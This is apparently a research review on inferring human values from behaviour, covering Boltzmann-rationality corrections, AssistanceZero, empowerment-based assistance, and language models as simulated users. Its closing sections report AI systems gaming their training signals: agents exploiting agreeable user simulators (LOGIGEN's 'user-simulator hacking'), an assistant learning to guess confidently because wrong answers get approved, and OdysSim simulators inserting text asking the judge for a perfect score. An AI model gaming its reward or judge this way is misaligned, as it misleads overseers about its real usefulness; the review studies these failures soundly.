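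An assigned goal is also only a partial ground truth, because people bring their own preferences to the task. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a short path around an obstacle, and noted that someone might also like to pass it on the left or keep well away from it. Researchers can instead check whether the inferred preferences predict a person's other choices, or ask people how well the system served them. Neither check is conclusive, because accurate predictions don't guarantee that the inferred values are right, and people's ratings can be biased.

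### Two corrections to the Boltzmann formula

Two early studies tested the model of human planning that robots usually assume. When people can choose between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130, they tend to take the $100, although the gamble pays $104 on average. A robot that uses the Boltzmann formula with money as the reward can't predict this, because no value of β makes the option with the lower average payoff the more likely choice.

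*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) kept the formula but replaced the payoffs and probabilities with the distorted versions from prospect theory. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the certain $100 is worth 57.5 and the gamble is worth 44.0, so the formula now favours the safe choice.

The researchers asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car as a traffic light turned yellow. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Accelerating was the better choice in one version, where the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, and stopping was better in the other, where the chance was 95%. Most people chose to stop in both. The model based on prospect theory fitted their answers better than the ordinary Boltzmann model.

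Each model was scored on how well it matched people's choices. The new model had an advantage because it had six adjustable parameters and the old model had one, but the old model could not have predicted that most people would choose the worse option. Stopping may not have been a mistake, though. Kwon and colleagues judged it by the fines they had assigned, but a participant may not want to run a red light, whatever the cost. In that case, an AI that attributed the choice to a distorted sense of risk would have missed something the participant values.

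In a second task, a robot arm and a person stacked cups together. The robot used the new model to predict when its partner would choose a safe but less rewarding action, and kept out of the way. People finished more efficiently with this robot than with one that used the Boltzmann formula, and they preferred it. The robot only had to avoid a collision, so it didn't need to distinguish caution that reflected a person's values from caution that was an error.

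Bobu and colleagues corrected a different fault in the formula. Suppose a person can walk around an obstacle on the left or the right, and likes both routes equally. The formula gives each route a probability of 50%. If the right side has three almost identical routes instead of one, the formula gives each of the four routes 25%, so the predicted chance of going left falls by half. But the extra routes seem to give the person little reason to go left so much less often.

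Their model, LESS, divides each route's weight by the number of similar alternatives:

P(route) ∝ exp(reward of route) / similarity of route to all the available routes

The test compared two groups, so it did not require knowing anyone's true preferences. In the first group, people had one good route on each side, and 47.5% went left. The second group had one good route on the left and three on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that 23% of them would go left, while LESS predicted the same 47.5% as in the first group. The result was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). The second group had only 37 people, so the true figure could be from about 25% to 57%. This is good evidence against the Boltzmann prediction but only weak evidence for the exact figure from LESS.

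The difference matters for value inference as well as prediction. If 41% of people went left and the rest spread evenly over the three routes on the right, a Boltzmann observer with β = 1 would infer that the left route was worth ln(0.41/0.197) = 0.73 more than each of the others. But the first group's choices imply a very slight preference for the right. The observer's inferred preference for the left would come from the number of routes on the map. A designer who trained an AI on Boltzmann agents would build this error into the AI, even if people made no mistakes.

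Bobu and colleagues also compared how well the two models infer rewards. In simulation, where they knew the true rewards, LESS was more accurate. When people demonstrated movements to a robot arm, the researchers had no true rewards to check against, so they could show only that LESS made the inferences more robust.

### An assistant that doesn't know which house to build

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a much harder test, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, while the assistant sees only the person's actions.

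The researchers set this up as an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at first. Both try to maximise

E[Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)]

where s is the state of the world at step t, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant, γ is the discount factor, and θ stands for what the person wants, in this case the house. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. If the assistant thinks a block belongs in a certain place with probability p, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the assistant does better to leave the place empty unless p is above 50%. It may do better still to wait and watch.

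To estimate these probabilities, the assistant needs to know which houses are likely and how people go about building them:

P(house | actions) ∝ P(house) × P(actions | house)

The first term came from a collection of houses that people had built in Minecraft, and the second from a simulated person. A neural network trained on many simulated games predicted the house and the person's next actions, and a planning algorithm used these predictions to choose the assistant's moves. An assistant trained with an ordinary reinforcement learning method, which had to learn prediction and action together, gave almost no help. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any.

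Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight simulated people. Two learned only to maximise their reward, one of them roughly as Boltzmann rationality assumes. Three imitated recordings of five real people building houses in 18 games, nine of them with a human assistant. The other three combined imitation with planning, much as the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus did. The table shows one version of each approach and its error in predicting the actions of real people building alone.

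| Simulated person | Prediction error (lower is better) | House completed after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 96% |
| Maximises reward by planning | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitates recordings | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitates and plans | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | not applicable | 42% |

The reward maximisers built far faster than people and predicted them badly. The pure imitators predicted people best, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. Adding planning brought the imitators' speed close to that of people, with little loss of accuracy.

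The researchers then trained one assistant with each of the eight simulated people and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with reward maximisers did worst. This comparison matters most for the idea of training on synthetic agents, because the assistants differed only in their training partners. But the test was simulated, and six of the eight partners came from the same 18 recordings, so training with one of those six would have exposed an assistant to behaviour similar to that of the other five.

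For the test with people, the researchers chose an assistant trained with a simulated person who both imitated and planned. Each of the 16 participants got a different house that the assistant had not seen in training. They built it once for practice, then four more times in varying order: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate human builders and helpers, and with a human expert. Nobody told them which helper was which.

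Participants working toward an assigned goal placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert, with 90% margins of error of 0.3 to 0.5 points.

Participants were most impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. A person who wanted high walls would have had no reason to break the block, so the assistant lowered its estimate of how high the person wanted the whole wall to be. It had learned this by practising with simulated people who broke blocks they didn't want. Aiyen hoped for the same kind of learning when arguing that a tea-making robot would let its owner press the stop button.

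This is the best evidence so far that an ability to infer goals can transfer from simulated people to real ones. The transfer did use human data, since people designed the houses and the simulated builder learned from recordings of people playing eighteen games. That is a small number of games, which supports the suggestion in Aiyen's discussion that a modest amount of human data might be enough. No participant played with an assistant trained only on reward maximisers, so the study doesn't show how much worse people would have fared without the recordings.

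The assigned goal also made the task easier than helping people in general. Each participant had a complete blueprint that never changed, and the task gave them no reason to depart from it. Someone designing her own house might change her mind about the windows, or want to build the roof herself because she enjoys it. The shared reward has no term for that enjoyment. Laidlaw and colleagues warn of a related danger in one of the training methods they tried, in which an assistant that earns points only for its own blocks may have a reason to stop the person from placing any.

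### What "learned values" means in a study of altruism

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI systems learned the altruistic values of two cultural groups by watching them play a video game, then applied those values to a new situation. Nobody told the participants how generous to be, so the values the systems learned were not assigned.

In the experiment, 190 white and 110 Latino adults in the United States played a version of Overcooked with two separate kitchens and separate scores. The participant had a short walk to the onions, while the cook in the other kitchen had a long one and kept asking for help. Participants didn't know that this cook was a computer program. They could put onions on a shared counter for the other cook, but doing so took time away from making their own soup. In the first round, Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions per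 soup they delivered, and white participants gave away 0.14 (p < 0.001).

The researchers then used IRL to find a reward function for each group. They described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, such as the cook's position and whether the other cook had an onion. A neural network turned these numbers into a reward, and the researchers adjusted the network until an agent that maximised the reward moved about the kitchen as the group had. The study's "learned values" are essentially the two agents' rewards for the other cook having an onion. These were 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino players and 0.08 for the agent trained on white players, on a scale where an onion in one's own pot was worth 1.

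For the new situation, the researchers wrote a donation task. An agent with a good income decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. Both have unpredictable expenses. The researchers decided by hand that "other agent has onion" corresponds to "other agent has the resource" and that "onions in pot" corresponds to "I have the resource". They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. The agent's reward at each step was therefore

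1 if it has money + w if the other agent has money − 1 if its own balance falls to zero

with w set to 0.27 or 0.08. A new round of reinforcement learning found the best way to behave under each reward. The agent with w = 0.27 donated more.

This result was expected, because if an agent maximises A + wB, raising w can never make the best policy achieve less of B, which here is the time that the other agent has money. The experiment shows that the AI can reuse a number from one task in another once a person has specified what the number refers to. No human took part in the donation task, so the study doesn't show whether the Latino participants would have donated more than the white ones, or whether people who are generous with onions are also generous with money. Oliveira and colleagues say that future research should test this, and that a mismatch would mean the AI was "culturally misaligned".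 They cite Maasai men in East Africa, who played an economic game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local tradition of giving.

It is also doubtful that the two numbers describe values. Participants the program helped in the second round shared about twice as many onions in the third as in the first. This change was larger than the difference between the two groups, and it followed a single 60-second round. If IRL had used the third round, it would have found different "values" for the same people. A more natural explanation is that they wanted to treat others fairly all along and revised their view of what was fair or normal in this game. That explanation separates what people want from what they believe, which a reward function fitted to one round can't do.

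A participant who shared nothing may have been selfish, but she may also have overlooked the requests or assumed that the point of the game was to win. The method assigns her a low value on helping in all three cases. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured behaviour, not beliefs or intentions. They also note that sharing cost participants no money, because everyone received the same $2.

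Finally, the numbers describe group averages. An earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports that gender, age, race and political views together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Knowing a person's ethnicity would therefore usually do little to help an AI guess how generous she is. Men also shared more than women, and the effect of gender was twice as large as the difference between the cultural groups. The Latino sample was 48% male, compared with 22% for the white sample. The group difference remained after the researchers controlled for gender, but the agents trained on each group's raw behaviour, so some of the cultural difference they learned was probably due to gender.

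The scores in this study compare each agent with the people it learned from. An agent that faithfully imitated a group would pass this test even if it hadn't identified the group's values. A stronger test would have the agent predict what the same people will do in a task it hasn't seen, then compare the prediction with what they do.

### Clicks and stated preferences

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, infer preferences outside the laboratory. Their users pursue their own goals, and the systems can learn from far more behaviour than any experimenter could record. Many of these systems treat a click or longer viewing time as a sign that the user wanted the item.

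Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), used a mathematical model to analyse what can go wrong even if a company wants to make its users happy. Each user in the model has an impulsive side, which may keep consuming whatever comes next, and a reflective side, which weighs the benefit against other uses of the time. The company sees only the combined behaviour.

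In a simplified example, each video takes time that a viewer values at 1 unit. On the first feed, videos are worth 1.5 each and she has a 50% chance of continuing after each one, so she watches two on average and gains 2 × 0.5 = 1. Videos on a second feed are worth only 1.05 but are harder to stop watching, and she continues 90% of the time. She now watches ten on average and gains 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. A system that infers value from engagement will rate the second feed five times as high, although she gains half as much from it. If the system continues in this direction and offers videos worth 0.95 that she continues watching 95% of the time, she will watch twenty on average and lose 1. Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts that engagement will climb steadily in this way until users reflect on the loss and suddenly quit.

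In other cases, engagement rises because the content has improved and users are happier. Watching time alone doesn't distinguish these cases from those where engagement rises but users are no happier. The viewer is like the reluctant smoker, and her decision to delete the app corresponds to his day-ahead choices.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter users' behaviour with their stated preferences. They collected the posts that the site's engagement-based algorithm picked for each user and the latest posts from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about both. The algorithm favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked, and said these posts made them feel worse about the other side.

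The score here came from people's own statements, which may also be wrong. Someone may say she dislikes angry posts because that is the respectable answer. In the study, ranking posts by stated preference reduced anger and hostility, but it also risked showing people more of what they already agreed with. When clicks and statements disagree, at least one of them is a poor guide to what a person values, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

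If an AI trained on simulated users has a wrong planner, more data on human behaviour doesn't make up for a wrong model of how people turn preferences into actions. Recommender systems have had enormous amounts of data from real people, so they face no shift from simulated users to human ones, yet they can still mistake an impulse for a preference.

### Helping people without inferring their goals

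Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem. An assistant that can't tell what someone wants could still help by increasing that person's empowerment, or influence over her own future. The standard definition is

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state of the world, A is the sequence of actions a person takes over some period, and S′ is the state at the end. I is their *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing A reveals about S′, and the maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If the result of each sequence is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states she can reach. A woman who can get to four rooms in the next minute has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If an assistant unlocks a door to four more, she has 3 bits. If she is in a vehicle that ignores her steering, she has 0 bits, however many places it might take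 her.

The formula contains no reward function or planner, so an assistant that uses it needs information about what the person could do, but not about what she wants or how she decides. If this worked, much of the gap between simulated agents and people would stop mattering.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues tested the idea with real people in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). In simulations, they found cases where increasing a person's empowerment worked better than guessing the person's goal, because the goal was ambiguous or missing from the assistant's list. They then trained an assistant to help people fly the spacecraft in Lunar Lander, using a simpler measure because true empowerment takes too long to compute. The assistant helped people land. Because the experimenters had assigned that goal, the result shows that the assistant made the craft easier to control, but doesn't show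 that it served goals the pilots chose themselves.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) used only artificial agents. One agent learned to maximise the number of states another could reach, for example by opening a door for it, and did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate empowerment in more complicated settings, including Overcooked, but its "humans" were simulated too. Of the three studies, only the first provides evidence about people.

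Maximizing empowerment also harms a person who would be better off with fewer options. Suppose an assistant can lock up a man's cigarettes every evening. Leaving them out gives him two possible evenings, or 1 bit of empowerment, and locking them up gives him one, or 0 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment will therefore always leave them out. The contented smoker, who smokes on 80% of evenings and gains 1.39 each time, gains an average of 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11 per evening from this. The reluctant smoker loses an average of 0.8 × 0.61 = 0.49.

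If he is as likely to be reluctant as not, leaving the cigarettes out is the better choice, and an assistant that maximises his options does this without inferring his values. Locking them up becomes better once the probability that he is reluctant exceeds about 70%. An assistant that infers values could act on evidence of his reluctance, but one that maximises his options each evening will ignore it, even if he asks for the lock. Empowerment is therefore a sensible default when an assistant knows little about a person, but it becomes a worse guide as the assistant learns more.

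### Byrnes's objections and Cannell's answers

Cannell wants to use empowerment for a much larger purpose, as a goal for AGI. He argues that more power makes almost any long-term aim easier to achieve, so an AI that increases people's power also serves their long-term values, whatever those are. The AI would then not need to predict exactly what people will want in the distant future.

In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, which includes Cannell's replies, Byrnes objects that people want power so they can use it to get other things, such as friendship, beauty and fun. Getting these usually uses up time, money or other options. Byrnes argues that an AI that wanted humanity to be as empowered as possible would never want people to make that trade, and might even prevent them from wanting to.

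Cannell answers that the AI should maximise people's power at a particular time. If its goal is for people to be as powerful as possible in 2048, how they use that power in 2049 has no bearing on that goal. Byrnes accepts that an AI that stably held exactly this goal would avoid the problem he had raised. But he doubts that anyone could train an AI to have exactly the intended goal, a difficulty that applies to other goals too.

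A second objection is that the AI might change people for the worse in the meantime. Byrnes grants that friendship and fun tend to make people more powerful, but says that a strong enough optimiser would find the cases where they don't. For example, an AI might set up automated contracts that manage cooperation better than trust does, and remove people's feelings of trust and friendship. People would then be more empowered according to the AI's measure, but Byrnes would consider this a terrible outcome.

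Cannell thinks this is unlikely if the AI's idea of the humanity it is empowering doesn't allow it to change people much. He says any successful plan needs such a restriction, because otherwise an AI could satisfy people's values by replacing the people. This is a reasonable reply, but it relies heavily on the restriction. Someone has to specify which changes to a person are acceptable, and the formula for empowerment doesn't help with that. Aiyen's rule of scoring an AI by the user's original goal had the same problem.

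Cannell also concedes that empowerment is a proxy only for long-term values. He would have the AI learn a separate model of what people want in the short term, which he expects to be much easier than modelling their distant goals. Data on short-term wants is easier to collect, since people reveal them all day long. But those wants include craving a cigarette and wanting to watch another video, and the AI would have to decide which of them to serve. Cannell's proposal therefore still needs value inference for the choices where people's impulses most often conflict with their other goals.

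## Language models as stand-ins for people

Hand-coded agents have only the biases their programmers chose to include. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so a simulated person built from one might have human biases that no programmer listed. Simulated people are also easy to make, because a designer only has to write a short description of a customer and what he wants, then ask the model to reply as that customer would. The customer's goal is known because it is in the description. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes several systems that train AI agents with simulated users of this kind, who range from cooperative to vague or emotional.

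### Human errors in human writing

People often write about their own mistakes. A smoker may describe online how he gave in to a craving, why it seemed reasonable at the time, and how he regretted it the next day. To predict such text well, a language model has to learn something about how people come to act against their own wishes. This is a good reason to take seriously Cannell's claim that AI will share human biases. What the model learns could also help with value inference, because people's regrets and explanations are evidence about which of their choices were mistakes.

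Language models reproduce some human errors. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated an experiment in which people forecast demand for a product. When demand only fluctuates around a stable average, a forecaster should ignore the latest figure, but people moved their forecasts 59% of the way towards it. Someone who forecast 100 and then saw sales of 120 would typically forecast about 112 next. The models overreacted too, but less than people did.

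Models can also exaggerate human tendencies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. People cooperate more when they may meet again, and *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found the same in language models. But the models also cooperated more when the instructions mentioned future rounds but said the chance of one was zero. They may have been responding to the wording instead of the incentive.

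Explanations from language models are less reliable than their fluency suggests. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) used people's reasons, such as one person's doubt that plant-based ingredients would protect well enough, to predict whether they intended to buy a product. People's own reasons gave the best predictions, while reasons from language models often made the predictions worse. A simulated smoker might give a convincing account of his relapse that doesn't match why real smokers relapse.

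### Expecting people to be rational

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models predict and interpret people's choices. The prediction test used 9,831 gambling problems from choices13k, the dataset that Peterson and colleagues had used to compare theories of choice. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3, predicted which gamble a participant would choose.

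When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. The study's error figures imply that GPT-4o predicted the gamble with the higher average payoff in about 97% of problems, while most people chose it in about 74%.

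Models that answered without reasoning first were less rational but no better at predicting people's choices. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and these predictions were less rational and came closer to what people had chosen.

When Liu and colleagues asked the models to make the choices themselves, as a simulated user would, the models were similarly rational. A woman simulated this way would probably accept the coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100, so an AI that had practised only with such users might misread a real woman's refusal.

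The second test was a small exercise in value inference. In an earlier psychology experiment, people saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For instance, someone who takes that sweet over two others together shows a stronger liking than someone who had no alternative. The rational model for this task assumes that people choose by the Boltzmann formula and works backwards from their choices to their preferences.

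| Comparison of rankings | Correlation, sweets | Correlation, electric shocks |
|---|---|---|
| People and the rational model | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o and the rational model | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o and people | 0.97 | 0.87 |

(The study had two versions of the rational model, and the table uses whichever fitted better. GPT-4o reasoned step by step.)

GPT-4o therefore interpreted other people's choices much as humans do. Psychologists had already found that people expect others to be more rational than they are, and Liu and colleagues conclude that language models match this expectation better than they match actual behaviour. The evidence that the expectation is wrong comes from the gambles, where assuming that people are this rational predicts their choices badly. The sweets experiment can't prove that the shared interpretation is wrong, because nobody recorded what the choosers really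 liked.

This makes the problem hard for designers to notice. If they ask volunteers whether simulated users seem realistic, the volunteers may approve of users who are too rational, because they expect people to behave that way. The human judges in Cannell's simbox could make the same mistake.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated both of these tests on 2026 models, but several studies have examined related questions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which reason before answering make choices more consistent with expected utility theory. Without explicit instructions about the task, they default to maximising expected gains. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found in older models.

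Other results are more mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, report that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences but often give rational answers to questions about beliefs. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, says that language models discount the future more steeply than people do but choose more consistently between gambles. A designer therefore can't correct a simulated user by making it uniformly less rational.

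Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked whether models change their choices for the same reasons as people. They gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4, a choice between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Suppose the product is jam, and a shopper values each jar at

a × quality − b × price

According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, a setting that makes jam seem like a treat raises the weight on quality (a) relative to the weight on price (b). A setting that makes it seem like a routine purchase does the opposite.

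Every model chose the expensive product more often when the description suggested a treat, and on average the rate more than doubled. But the weights the models gave to quality and price often didn't change as the theory predicts. Sun and colleagues could measure these weights in ten models, using five kinds of description. The model became both more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price in only 26% of the combinations of model and description. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably produced more humanlike behaviour.

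This difference is serious for value inference because the observer wants to learn the weights. A simulated shopper could buy the expensive jam as often as a real one at today's prices, but react differently when the price rises. However, Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory and earlier human experiments, and did not recruit shoppers themselves, so the 26% accurately measures the gap between models and people only if the theory describes people well.

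### Real and simulated customers with the same tasks

Two studies from 2026 replaced simulated customers with real people in τ-bench, a widely used test of AI customer-service agents. The customer has a task, such as returning an air purifier, and the agent has to find the order and follow the shop's rules. A program then checks whether the shop's records have changed correctly.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared several groups of people, while *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared many simulators.

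| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 40 in each of nine groups, from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451, all in the US |
| Tasks | 18, in retail | 165, in retail and air travel |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Simulated customers | GPT-4o | 31 models |
| Agent's success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Agent's success with simulated customers | 50%, by choice of tasks | Up to 77.8% |

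In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent appeared to perform better with customers simulated by most general-purpose models than it did with people. The simulated customers were more cooperative and gave more information at the start. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% for people. When asked for his name and postcode, one participant typed only those. The simulated customer with the same task answered in full sentences and explained that he didn't remember his order number. The simulated customer finished in three turns, while the participant took eight.

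An AI that learns to infer values from customers simulated by a language model may come to expect people to state clearly what they want. A simulated smoker whose description says he wants to quit might say so in his first message, while a real smoker may mention it only after several conversations, or not at all.

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers can both underestimate and overestimate an agent's success with real people. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had always failed with a simulated customer to those it had always completed. With US participants, the agent completed 31% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39% of those it had completed 60% of the time. These errors partly cancel out, so the overall success rates were similar, at 50% in simulation and 45% with participants. The gap averaged 15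 points across the six levels.

Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. The researchers sorted tasks by only five simulated attempts each, and a task with a 20% chance of success has a 33% chance of failing all five times. Some of the tasks that seemed hardest would therefore have looked easier in any second test. But this can't explain the differences between groups, because their tasks came from the same pool.

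The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). This difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 of them were AAVE speakers. The simulator was also less accurate for AAVE speakers, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Because the researchers recruited by race and dialect together, they can't separate the effects of each.

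For participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant. The simulator's error averaged 18.9 points for Indian participants and 13.0 for Standard American English speakers of the same age. An AI trained with simulated users could therefore perform better for some people than for others, even if its average performance looked acceptable.

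Simulated customers also gave misleading opinions. GPT-5.1's ratings of the conversations exaggerated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%. The automatic check was also a poor guide to people's opinions. People judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Writing down a customer's goal in advance therefore doesn't guarantee a correct score for how well an agent served it.

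These comparisons probably understate how much real customers vary. Participants were role-playing, with none of their own money at stake. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which people seemed careless. In a trial, it rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that one of the researchers had accepted, so the filtering may have removed some unusual but genuine behaviour.

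### An assistant that transferred to people

Training with an imperfect simulated user can still produce something that helps people. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant to think beyond its next reply. Ordinary training rewards a language model for one good response at a time, which encourages it to guess what the user means instead of asking. CollabLLM scores each reply by how the rest of the conversation is likely to go:

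score of a reply = E[success at the task + engagement − cost of length]

To estimate this average, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns. They compared the result with a known goal, such as an existing article the user was supposed to want. Another language model judged engagement. The assistant, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, learned to prefer replies that led to better conversations.

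Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an AI assistant. Each person chose a topic from a list and worked with CollabLLM, the original Llama model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. Compared with the original, CollabLLM raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. About 57% of its users rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% for the original.

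This is good evidence of transfer. Participants also had more freedom than those in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, who built an assigned house. Someone writing a personal statement, for example, has to decide what to say about herself. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of".

The behaviour that transferred, though, was mainly asking questions. Asking a writer what tone she prefers requires a much less accurate model of people than inferring it from her behaviour. CollabLLM also learned to ask imperfectly. In a separate test with questions that were sometimes ambiguous, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but it directly answered only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%. Some participants complained that it asked them to repeat information they had already given.

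### Exploiting a simulator's errors

Mistakes in a simulator make test scores inaccurate. They do more damage in training, which changes the agent to increase its score, including by methods that work only because the simulator is wrong.

Suppose a user's request has two possible meanings, and an assistant's first guess is right 70% of the time. The assistant gets a reward of 1 for satisfying the user. It can guess and sound confident, or it can ask which meaning the user intended, which reduces the reward by 0.1 to account for the time and effort. With real users who accept only correct answers, the average reward is 0.7 for guessing and 0.9 for asking, so asking is better.

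A simulated user that tends to agree with the assistant might approve of 80% of wrong answers. Guessing would then score 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 in training, compared with 0.9 for asking, so the assistant would learn to guess, and its value to real users would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. If the simulated user approved of only half the wrong answers, guessing would score 0.85 and the assistant would still learn to ask. In this example, the simulated user's error changes what the assistant learns only if it approves of more than two-thirds of wrong answers.

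*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns of this kind of agreement with an assistant's errors. It proposes training the simulator to resemble real users more closely before using it to train anything else.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) observed a similar failure, which it calls user-simulator hacking. It compared agents trained with two versions of a simulated user that differed in temperature, a setting for how randomly a language model chooses its words. The agent trained with the more predictable user earned higher rewards and improved faster, but it became worse at the actual tasks, as tests with other simulated users helped to show. The agent had apparently learned to phrase its questions in ways that drew favourable replies from that particular simulator.

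This resembles the arbitrary conventions that self-play agents develop with their copies, and more variety helps here too. *LOGIGEN* found that a more varied simulator reduced the problem. But the agent has to be able to learn from that variety. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tried several ways of training agents with simulated users who left out necessary information, and none served such users better than training with users who supplied everything. An agent may learn little from tasks it lacks the information to complete, much as TALENTS learned little from cooks who couldn't finish a soup.

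For value inference, the most dangerous simulated user would be one that agrees too readily with the AI about what the user values. The AI could then earn a high score by suggesting a plausible desire and getting the user to agree. Scoring the AI against the goal in the simulated user's description would prevent this, but a real person has no such description, and their agreement might be the only feedback available.

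### Stronger models and human conversations

More capable language models aren't reliably better simulated users. Zhou and colleagues scored simulators out of 100 on how closely they resemble people, combining six measures that include how users share information and how they rate the agent. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

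OpenAI's models improved from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Google's fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so it can't rule out recent progress, but it gives no reason to assume progress will come automatically.

One explanation is that companies train these models to be good assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants made worse simulated users. A good assistant is patient and clear, but many customers are not. Naous and colleagues therefore trained models to write the user's side of a conversation. When GPT-4o helped these simulated users with coding and mathematics, its score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

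Naous and colleagues take this fall as a sign of greater realism, but a simulated user can also be difficult in ways that people aren't. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one of these models, UserLM-8B, scored only 62.0 for resemblance to people and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The other three models built to imitate users or human behaviour scored at most 67.2. Agents succeeded less often with all four than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions.

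Better instructions haven't solved the problem either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did and showed no more frustration than before. Its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A narrower instruction from Seshadri and colleagues, to limit politeness, reduced the simulator's error for the groups it had represented worst.

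Designers can also reward a simulator for seeming human, but the simulator may then exploit the judge that scores it. In *OdysSim* (2026), some simulated people learned to insert remarks saying that their relationship deserved a perfect score. Others gave short, generic replies, because the judge deducted points for mistakes and vague replies contain fewer. After noticing these problems, the researchers nearly eliminated the inserted remarks by penalising them, and changed the scoring to discourage vague replies.

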